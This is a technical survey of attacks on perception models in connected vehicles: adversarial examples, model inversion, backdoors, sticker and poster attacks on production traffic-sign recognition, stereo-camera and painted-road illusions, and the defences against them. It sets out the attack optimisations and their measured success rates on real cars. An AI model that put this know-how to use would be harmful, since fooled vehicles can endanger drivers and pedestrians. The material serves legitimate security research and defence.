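# Adversarial examples, model inversion and backdoors against radio and camera perception in connected vehicles

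## Perception models in connected vehicles and three ways to attack them

A connected vehicle is a car, lorry or bus that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment and mobile networks. Many also carry cameras and radar, and interpret the measurements with perception models. These models are functions that a computer has tuned on large sets of examples to turn measurements into information about the surroundings, such as the position of a car or the best radio beam.

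Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make learned models fail or leak information. In its taxonomy of the field, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attacks to 1988. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small input changes that would make a model err, using the model's own gradients, which show how its output responds to each part of its input. Within a few years, vehicles had become a subject of their own. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the problem, already cited 239 works.

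An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use to make an unmodified model give a wrong output. Model inversion reconstructs private data from what a model outputs, stores or sends. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a pattern, object or signal.

### One car at one junction

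A car approaches a town junction at 50 km/h. A stop sign stands on the right, a van crosses from the left, and a parked lorry hides a pedestrian about to step into the road.

The front camera delivers many images a second, each a grid of numbers with three colour values per pixel. A camera detector turns this grid into a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as "van" or "stop sign", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards entries whose confidence falls below a threshold. The hidden pedestrian is missing from the list because no light from there reaches the lens, but a stop sign in plain view can also disappear from it if its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Other camera models output lane markings or the positions of objects in three dimensions.

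Ordinary production cars use camera perception models. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes automated lane centring as widespread in cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Lane centring steers the car by the markings that a camera model detects.

Radar sends out radio waves, and its software uses the echoes to calculate each reflecting surface's distance, angle and approach speed. The result is a dense grid of echo strengths. According to *RADE-Net* (2026), a paper on radar detection in bad weather, conventional processing then applies an adaptive threshold to the grid and groups what passes into a sparse cloud of points. A radar model takes either the points or the fuller grid as input. Like the camera detector, it outputs a list of boxes and classes. Radar can also add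 a measured speed, because the echo directly gives the van's motion towards or away from the car.

It is harder to establish how widely production radar uses learned models, because most of the public evidence comes from companies describing their own products. *AI/ML Gets the Most From Radar*, published in about 2022 by the parts supplier Aptiv, says that cars already on sale use machine learning to classify vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. Bosch's *Operating principle of the front and corner radar* says the firm's latest radar has enough computing power for deep-learning perception, but not what any given carmaker runs on it. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, lists machine-learned models among the software that combines data from the sensors, including imaging radar, in its sixth-generation system.

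Most production radars run a fixed chain of processing inside the sensor and pass on only the detected points, according to the chip maker NVIDIA. For one long-range radar, the points take up 0.064 megabytes per frame, compared with 6 megabytes for the raw signal. NVIDIA sells a platform that would send the raw signal to a central computer, and it demonstrated this in 2026, but it still cites research papers for the networks that use such data. One reason for the delay, according to *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025), is that networks that work on the dense grid are hard to fit onto the small processors in car radars, even though they detect objects better than classical processing. Attacks on these networks therefore apply to few cars for now.

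Some models manage the radio link. To exchange large amounts of data, a car and a base station can use millimetre-wave radio, which works in narrow beams, so they have to find a pair of beam directions that meet. A beam-selection model takes in easily obtained data, such as the car's position, a camera image or the strength of a few test beams, and outputs the number of the beam most likely to work. Another type of radio model classifies a stretch of received signal by the modulation the transmitter uses (its way of encoding bits on the wave) or by whether the signal comes from a jammer.

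Almost none of this is in cars. In *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks*, a survey from Chalmers and several German universities, Shatov, Schieler and colleagues (2026) find that learned methods have become mainstream in research on the physical layer, the part of a radio system that deals with the waves themselves. But they call practical implementations "mostly still in their infancy". Standards are moving toward learned methods. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, first studied AI for the 5G radio interface in Release 18, finished in 2024, and went on to beam management and positioning in Release 19.

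### What the car sends out

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is the radio link between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units and networks. In its basic form, it carries short messages about the sender's position, speed and direction, or about the state of a traffic light. This basic form is in production on a small scale. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), an article in a business daily, reports that carmakers in China delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, the version built on mobile-phone technology, in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of new cars. India has published a plan to require it in every motor vehicle from October 2028, and an unnamed industry source told the newspaper that Chinese authorities had begun work on a compulsory standard.

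Short messages would not reveal the pedestrian behind the lorry unless the pedestrian carried a transmitter. Collaborative perception might. Vehicles or roadside units that do have a clear view share what they perceive, and the approaching car merges it with its own measurements. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, sort such systems by what travels over the link:

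- raw sensor data, which keep the most information and need the most bandwidth;
- feature maps, grids of numbers computed inside the sender's model that summarise what lies at each place in the scene;
- finished detections, which are small but have lost the finer detail.

In research, connected vehicles most often share feature maps. The exchange happens 10 to 20 times a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 to 1.4 metres between exchanges. The C-V2X warnings in today's cars do not share feature maps. The technique is still at the research stage, and its developers test it in simulation and on recorded drives.

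Collaborative perception lets an attacker mislead a car through the feature maps it receives from others, a route that does not exist when a car relies only on its own sensors. A digital signature proves who sent a feature map, but not that the map matches the street. In the threat analysis in *Multi-Domain Security for 6G ISAC*, Keskin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) assume that the cryptography works as designed, and still have to account for compromised vehicles and roadside units that send false data under valid credentials.

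Cars can also train a model together through federated learning, which keeps each vehicle's recordings in the vehicle. In each round, a server sends the current model to every participating vehicle. Each vehicle uses its own recordings to compute how the model's parameters should change and returns only that update. The server then averages the updates and applies the average to the model. In the simplest version, vehicle $k$ returns the gradient $g_k$ of its training error, and the server replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\,\bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is the mean of the gradients and $\eta$ is a step size. Among vehicles, this too is mostly a research method, and researchers usually test it by dividing a dataset among simulated cars.

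### Adversarial examples: a small change to the input

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for its input, $y$ for the correct output, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

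Here $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on its size. This may be a limit on the largest change to any pixel value in a digital image, the printed area of a sticker, or the transmitted power of a radio attack. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ minimises $L(f_\theta(x+\delta),t)$ instead. In collaborative perception, a malicious participant can add $\delta$ to the feature map it sends rather than to the camera input.

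A model without hidden layers shows why small changes can have large effects. Suppose its score for "van" is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, where every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means that a van is present. The van at the junction scores 0.6. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.01, and so lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the van drops out of the list.

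Random noise of the same size would have little effect, because changes with random signs mostly cancel. The typical shift would be 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The attacker's only advantage over random noise is knowing which way to change each input. An attacker who can reach only 50 of the 1,000 inputs, say with a sticker, has to change each by 0.2 to get the same effect as changing them all. This is why printed patches tend to be garish, while attacks spread over a whole digital image can be invisible.

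Real detectors are not linear, but for small changes to the input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can be used as the weights are in the example. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing each input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and after each one brings the total change back within the budget. For attacks in the street, researchers often optimise the pattern using the average loss over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, since a pattern that works from only one viewpoint is of little use against a moving car.

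### Model inversion: from numbers back to the scene

Suppose an outsider obtains numbers $z$ that a vehicle computed from a private input, and knows the function $h$ that produced them. The attacker then looks for an input that would have given the same numbers:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert h(x)-z\rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

In feature inversion, $h$ is the part of the model that turns an image into features, and $z$ is a feature map that the vehicle shared. In gradient inversion, $h(x)$ is the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x),y)$, and $z$ is the update that the vehicle sent during shared training; the attacker usually has to recover or guess the label $y$ too. The term $R$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises inputs that do not look like natural images. This term is necessary because features discard detail, so many different images may fit the same $z$. However, some of the detail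 in a convincing reconstruction can then come from $R$ rather than from the real scene. An attacker with enough sample data can also skip the search and train a second network to turn features into images directly.

A gradient can contain the image it was computed from, as a linear model shows. With score $s = w\cdot x + b$ and loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, the gradient is $(s-y)\,x_i$ with respect to weight $w_i$ and $(s-y)$ with respect to the offset $b$. Dividing the first by the second gives every input $x_i$ exactly, unless the prediction was already perfect. If the vehicle averages the gradient over many images before sending it, the same division gives only a weighted blend of those images, which makes the attack much harder.

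### Backdoors: a second lesson hidden in training

A backdoor attacker wants a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears. Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, $t$ the output that the attacker wants, and $p$ the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Training then minimises a sum of two average losses, one over clean and one over triggered samples:

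$$\min_{\theta}\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(T(x)),t)\big]$$

If the altered samples are in the training set, ordinary training minimises this sum, so the attacker needs no cooperation from anyone at the carmaker. An attacker who controls the training code or sends updates in federated learning can influence the balance between the sum's two parts more directly.

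A model can learn both lessons because they need not depend on the same parameters. Suppose the linear model above had one more input, which was 0 in all clean data and 1 when the trigger was present. The weight on that input would have no effect on clean samples, so the clean loss would not constrain it and the poisoned samples alone would determine its value. Accuracy on clean data would not change. The parameters of a large network don't separate this neatly, but the network usually has enough spare capacity for something similar.

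A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first during training and then on the road. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. On the road, the attacker may only need to place an object at a junction.

### Attacks that look similar

Jamming floods a receiver with radio energy that drowns out the real signal. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rightly separates jamming from adversarial perturbation, since jamming removes information and would blind even a radar with no learned model. Signal spoofing forges information, for example by transmitting a fake echo that makes the radar report a car where none exists. Even a perfect model would report that car, because the measurement does contain the echo of one. In an adversarial example, the evidence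 for the right answer is normally still in the input, but the model gets it wrong. These categories can overlap. If an attacker uses the model's gradients to shape the transmitted wave, so that a faint signal causes an error that its strength alone cannot explain, the attack is an adversarial example even though it is sent by radio.

Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training data, whereas model inversion tries to reconstruct the record. Either attack could harm someone if the record shows their car passing a clinic on a certain morning.

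Ordinary data poisoning also tampers with training, but without a trigger. In the availability attacks that NIST describes, the model becomes less accurate overall, which the carmaker's routine accuracy checks will normally catch. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few samples the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, and the model still passes the accuracy checks.

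### What the attacker knows

In the linear example, the attacker needed the sign of every weight. An attack that uses such access to the model's structure and parameters is called a white-box attack. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If they include only final labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between labels. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Gray-box attacks fall between these two cases; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

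An attacker cannot query the perception model in someone else's car on the road, but can buy or rent the same type of car and experiment on that. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it with white-box access, and trying the result on the real target. Transfer often works because models that learn the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. According to research NIST cites, how well it works depends on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

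White-box access is often a generous assumption for an attack on one carmaker's sealed software, but it is much more realistic in shared systems. A federated learning server sends the current model to every participant, so any participant has white-box access by design. Collaborative perception is simplest when all vehicles run the same feature extractor, and a malicious owner can then inspect the copy in their own car. Where vehicles run different models, Zhang and colleagues let their attacker optimise on the local model and rely on the attack transferring to the victim's model. Testing with white-box access is useful even where such access is unlikely, because it estimates the worst case, which a vehicle that depends on secret parameters for its safety could face after a single leak.

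### Why success rates do not compare

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. An attempt may be a single camera frame, a tracked object or an entire drive. The intended result may be any error or one specific wrong answer, which is harder to produce. The model's error rate without an attack also matters. If a detector normally misses 20% of distant vans, a 30% miss rate under attack is a weak result.

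The success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack on collaborative perception varies widely with the measure used. In single frames, the attack moved a detected vehicle to the attacker's chosen position in 75 to 94% of attempts, where success meant that the detected and target boxes overlapped by more than half of their combined area. Over whole traffic scenes, it put the shifted vehicle's predicted path inside a danger zone around the victim in 25 to 50% of cases. In a driving simulator, where the victim could react, one variant caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios and another raised the risk of collision in 40%. Each measure is reasonable, but a study that reported only one would be hard to compare with studies that used the others.

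Downstream software accounts for much of the spread. If an attack works on 80% of frames, and frames are independent, it will succeed on ten frames in a row only about 11% of the time. A tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, can help the attacker by filling the gaps between successful frames, or hinder the attack by smoothing away false detections. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat any attack that succeeds on less than 90% of frames as unable by itself to mislead the module that predicts other vehicles' movements, though a tracker may make up the difference. They stress that fooling a component does not guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle.

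A backdoor attack's success rate means little without the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that always answers "no obstacle" would also give that answer whenever the trigger is present. Model inversion has no natural pass-or-fail result, so researchers score how similar the reconstruction is to the original, or whether a person or another program can recognise what it contains. A blurred image may score poorly on similarity but still be recognisable.

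Figures for defences need the most care. A low attack success rate against a defended model may mean only that the attacker in the experiment did not know about the defence. NIST reports that one group of researchers redesigned their attacks to target 13 published defences and got past all of them.

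## Printed patterns that fool traffic-sign cameras in production cars

Researchers have been printing patterns to fool traffic-sign cameras since at least 2017. Signs stand in public, stickers cost little, and sign-reading cameras are common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of them in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Yet almost all the earlier tests used academic models. How well the patterns work on production cars depends heavily on whether the attacker wants to hide a real sign from the camera or make it detect a fake one.

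### How a pattern survives distance, angle and light

A perturbation computed for one digital image would rarely work on a real sign. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and the light changes by the hour. The usual answer, averaging the loss over many views, is called expectation over transformation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the version behind RP2, an early sticker attack. Slightly simplified, the attacker solves

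$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+T(M\delta)),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+P(\delta)$$

Here $M$ is a mask that confines the pattern $\delta$ to part of the sign, $T$ is a random change of size, angle, position or brightness, and $t$ is the output the attacker wants. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the pattern small or faint, and $P$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In each round, the optimiser draws a batch of photographs and transformations, pastes the transformed pattern into each photograph, runs the model and averages the gradients. It then shifts the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Detail that helps from only one viewpoint contributes little to this average, so the pattern tends to develop features that work from many viewpoints.

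How well a printed patch works depends on the range of views used to optimise it. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) printed a patch made with a later method, SysAdv, which takes its range of sign sizes from recorded drives. They fixed it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. Beyond 12 metres the patch had no effect, because the camera could not capture enough of the pattern. It defeated the detector in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, and in all frames from 8 to 4 metres. In the last few metres the rate fell to 46%, because the optimisation had included few such close views.

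### Hiding a sign and making one appear

In a hiding attack, the attacker puts stickers on a real sign so that the detector misses it, and the car may drive through a junction where it should stop. The attacker designs the stickers using the detector's confidence that a sign is there as the loss to minimise. In an appearing attack, the attacker puts up a poster that the detector mistakes for a sign but people do not, and the car may brake for nothing. The poster needs no real sign nearby, so it can hang on a billboard or be carried on the back of a van.

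A related attack makes the model confuse one sign with another. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) place their patch only on the sign's rim, so that drivers can still read the number or symbol in the middle. They report success rates of up to 90% against academic classifiers. This type of attack has been tested less on production cars, and Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding signs because that disables the function outright.

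### Four production cars, thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars. They list five candidate models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, for a total of five pairs of car and sign.

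For each pair, the researchers tried three published hiding methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, all of which had already fooled models other than those used to compute the patterns in physical tests. They computed every pattern on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then used it against the car as a transfer attack. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph across the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep the lighting similar. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

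Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 failed in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that read both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and neither method could hide a speed limit from that car. Published success rates were a poor guide to which method would work, since RP2 produced one of the two successes despite having the lowest published transfer rate (18.9%), while FTE produced none despite having the highest (89.8%).

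The rates of 51.6% and 6.67% differ partly because the older figures mostly count camera frames, whereas the new one counts whole drives past a sign. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild all three methods because none had public code, although their versions came close to or exceeded the published rates on the original models. With only three runs, a pattern that worked half the time would still fail every run one time in eight.

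The 6.67% figure understates a determined attacker's chance of success. Someone who rents the vulnerable model can try the six stop-sign patterns on it, then use one that works against other cars with the same software. On that model, two cheap stickers hid the stop sign from the car's camera system in all six drives.

### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

To find out why there were so many failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. In every trial, three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that spot. The researchers call this design spatial memorisation.

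This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach into $m$ moments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $p_j$ be the chance that the attack works at moment $j$. A hiding attack has to work every time, while an appearing attack needs to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.2 seconds. If it can store a sign in memory in a tenth of a second, it has about 20 chances to do so. An attack that hides the sign has to work at every chance, so one that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds over the whole approach with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so at the same 90% rate it is almost certain to succeed, and even at 10% it would put a false sign into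 memory in 88% of approaches.

The calculation assumes the 20 moments are independent, but consecutive frames look alike, so an attack that fails in one is likely to fail in the next. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time. In a real approach, the success rate would normally be between 12% and 90%.

The success of a printed pattern also depends on distance. When Wang and colleagues printed RP2's stop-sign pattern and tested it on the model it was made for, it hid the sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average over the approach was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% after they accounted for sign memorisation, averaging over several speeds and memorisation times. With SIB, the same correction reversed the ranking of the hiding and appearing attacks. Frame by frame, its hiding attack on a known model did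 about three times as well as its appearing attack, but over a whole approach, hiding succeeded in 45.1% of cases and appearing in 87.6%.

However, spatial memorisation cannot explain all the failed attacks on the production cars. None of the six stop-sign patterns fooled the one car without it, and the only car that was fooled had it. Differences between the cars' unpublished models and the two substitute models must account for part of the result.

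### DiffSign: false signs from an image generator

If memory makes false signs more likely to work, a poster should fool production cars more easily than stickers on a real sign. A year later, a team including two of the same researchers tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their method, DiffSign, uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to create posters that resemble graffiti or a logo.

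An image generator of this type starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits a written prompt. DiffSign's prompt might describe a red shape with a ghost painted on it. The software pastes the resulting picture into a street scene, runs a YOLOv5 detector on it, and adjusts the starting noise and part of the text input so that the next picture scores better. The score has two parts. One is a similarity loss, which uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to keep the picture close to the ghost and away from the word "STOP". The other is the detection loss:

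$$L_d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\;\tau-c_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains the target sign, for the $k$ proposed boxes that best overlap the poster, and $\tau$ is the confidence the detector needs to report a sign. Only boxes below $\tau$ add to this loss, so once all $k$ exceed it, only the similarity loss affects the picture.

DiffSign's success depends mainly on the detection loss. In digital tests, its stop-sign pictures succeeded 82.2% of the time with that loss and 0.9% without it. Removing the similarity loss raised the rate to 88.6%, but many pictures then contained a legible "STOP", so they were little more than odd-looking stop signs. The image generator had little information about Chinese speed-limit signs, and pictures for those signs succeeded only 14.6% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers started the process from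 a picture of the real sign.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in sun, under cloud and at night. The attack succeeded in an average of 83.3% of frames. False speed limits worked in at least 96% of frames whatever the light, while the success rate for false stop signs fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

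The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters ten times per scenario, with the poster straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs, they moved each car away from the site to clear its memory. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "children crossing" warning. The overall success rate was 97%.

A study of 121 people tested whether the posters would pass unnoticed. Only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Most participants found the posters out of place, though 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 14% for older pixel-based patterns. In a separate test with 100 people, only 19% recognised a stop sign with its lettering removed. The detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of the pictures, because it relies more on shape and colour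 than on the word people look for.

DiffSign changes the 2025 picture less than a comparison of 97% with 6.67% suggests, because one experiment created false signs and the other hid real ones. Spatial memorisation would predict the result for false signs. DiffSign does show that the low success of hiding attacks was not evidence of generally robust sign recognition. However, it covered only two systems and two sign types, and the test on production cars went no further than the display. The researchers showed a vehicle stopping for a false stop sign only in a driving simulator, in ten runs out of ten. They also compared versions with and without the detection loss only digitally, on an academic detector, so a production car might also accept a cruder poster of the right shape and colour.

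### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues point out that because the system memorises signs, a defence against hiding only has to make the sign detectable long enough to be memorised once, but a defence against a false sign has to work throughout the approach.

**Adversarial training.** The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. An inner step finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and an outer step adjusts the model to withstand it:

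$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The finished model runs as fast as before, but it is weak against attacks unlike those used in training. Chen and colleagues scored stop-sign detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rises to 100% as both missed and false detections disappear. An ordinary detector scored 72.7% against the fast gradient sign method, while one trained on RP2 stickers scored 40.8%, so the training had made it more vulnerable to a different attack. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more consistent results.

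They also attacked the model that estimates the distance to the car ahead in openpilot, a driver-assistance system sold by comma.ai. Within 20 metres, mixed training cut the average error from 34 metres to 6 metres. But at 60 to 80 metres, the retrained model underestimated the distance by an average of 43 metres when the image contained only random noise.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to defend against unfamiliar attacks by training detectors on images that combine small, strong patches with a faint perturbation over the whole image. Training on bigger patches had failed, probably because they destroyed too much of the object. Against one kind of printed clothing that hides people from detectors, PBCAT raised average precision by 29.7 percentage points over earlier defences, using roughly as much computation as training an ordinary detector. It was not tested on signs. *Distilling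 Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small physical test with two printed bars on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and the same four trained with the paper's method did so in 12. The patterns were made using other models, so an attacker with access to the defended ones might do better.

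**Input filtering.** Blurring or compressing the image may remove the pattern before the image reaches the detector. This works better on faint digital noise than on bold stickers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, median blurring took about 20 milliseconds per image and raised the score under the fast gradient sign method from 72.7% to 85.5%, but under RP2 only from 89.0% to 89.5%. A diffusion model that repaints the image raised the RP2 score to 93.7%, but took one to two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

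Wu and colleagues compared several types of defence on the same detector. The table gives the share of images in which SysAdv hid a stop sign, the share in which a patch hid a car, the detector's mAP on ordinary images, and its running time relative to no defence.

| Defence | Stop sign hidden | Car hidden | mAP without attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 91.3% | 56.2% | 1× |
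| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 89.5% | 53.7% | 6.7× |
| Smoothing of sharp detail (LGS) | 52.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 1.1× |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 72.8% | 64.4% | 55.8% | 5.6× |
| Masking the image piece by piece (ObjectSeeker) | 65.1% | 91.3% | 55.7% | 96.6× |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 61.4% | 53.9% | 1× |
| AdROD, running continuously | 19.5% | 24.7% | 54.1% | 13.1× |

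Adversarial training offered the best trade-off for the object it was trained on but was much less effective for another object. AdROD is Wu and colleagues' own method, so other researchers need to confirm its good results.

SAC, a patch detector, looks for a suspicious region and paints over it. It did well against square, noisy patches on people but had no effect on the stop-sign attack in the table. DiffSign is even harder to detect because the attack fills the whole poster and looks like an ordinary picture. Ma and colleagues tested three patch detectors against it. DiffSign still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet, but with NutNet the car's sign detector recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Simple filters at high strength stopped only some attacks. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning fits its label, gave the most promising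 result. It caught false signs without lettering but missed those with lettering, even when people could not read the letters as a sign. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest making sign detectors rely more on text, which would force attackers to write "STOP" on their posters and make the attack obvious.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. PatchCleanser, for example, covers parts of the image with masks large enough that at least one must hide the whole patch. If the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can fool it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with an ordinary classifier this guarantee covered only 4.8% of German traffic-sign images, because a mask can hide the digits on speed-limit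 signs and make 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the share to 60.0%.

The defense required up to 666 runs of the model per image and reached 93.7% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 99.2% for an undefended classifier. Its guarantee covers one square patch on 2.4% of the image, whereas the two bars on the "Speed Limit 35" sign covered about 19% of the sign's surface. The guarantee also applies only to the reading of real signs, not to posters that imitate them.

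A real sign does not vanish while a car is driving towards it, so the on-demand version of the AdROD defence tracks each object and reacts when one disappears abruptly for three frames. It then runs up to ten variants of the detector, with weights newly generated from random numbers, so that an attacker cannot know in advance which models to fool. The defence adds 3% to the running time in normal driving. Under attack, the system slowed from 69 to 14 frames a second on a small vehicle computer.

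In the outdoor test, the check cut the success of the SysAdv patch to 5.8% of frames. In recordings from an outside security contest, with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, it cut success less, from 76% to 35%. Even that reduction would probably be enough for a car with spatial memorisation, since the sign reappears in most frames. But the check works only on a sign the car has already detected once, and a false sign that appears and stays never triggers it.

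A map could help a car reject a false stop sign in the middle of a motorway, because the map would show no sign there. But the map would also lack temporary signs at roadworks, so the car could not ignore every sign missing from it. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system used anything but the camera. They left the effect of maps to later work.

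### Repeating patterns that fool stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways between them. The distance is $fB/s$, where $f$ is the focal length, $B$ is the camera spacing and $s$ is the shift. A surface with a repeating pattern has many similar-looking points, so the software can match the wrong ones and calculate the wrong distance.

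Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this into an attack they could finely control. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They trace the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated.

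The attack worked on three learned depth models and on two classical matching algorithms, which involve no learning, so against those two it is not an adversarial example. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) had taken the more familiar approach of optimising a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into its background for learned stereo models. Retraining might help against such a texture, but classical algorithms cannot be retrained. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose using the similarity scores of the matches to detect and suppress suspicious depths.

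### PHANTOM: from a painted road to the radio network

A false detection can also affect cars whose cameras never captured the pattern. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulates a picture painted flat on the road and stretched to look like a standing vehicle from the height of a car's camera. For a camera at height $H$ and an illusion of height $h$ and width $w$ at distance $d$, the picture must be $dh/(H-h)$ long and $wH/(H-h)$ wide at its far edge. With a camera 1.5 metres up, a car-like shape 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide, seen from 8 metres, needs a conspicuous painting 16 metres long that widens to 5.4 metres.

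In the CARLA driving simulator, the illusion began to work within 10 metres and fooled the main test detector in every frame by 7 metres, at all speeds from 20 to 50 mph. Shuvo and Hossain tuned it on an older detector, YOLOv2, but it also worked on four others. In one of those four, the painted car and the original picture produced nearly identical features, with a correlation of about 0.97. The detector therefore recognises a convincing picture of a car, which makes PHANTOM closer to an optical illusion than to the sign patterns above.

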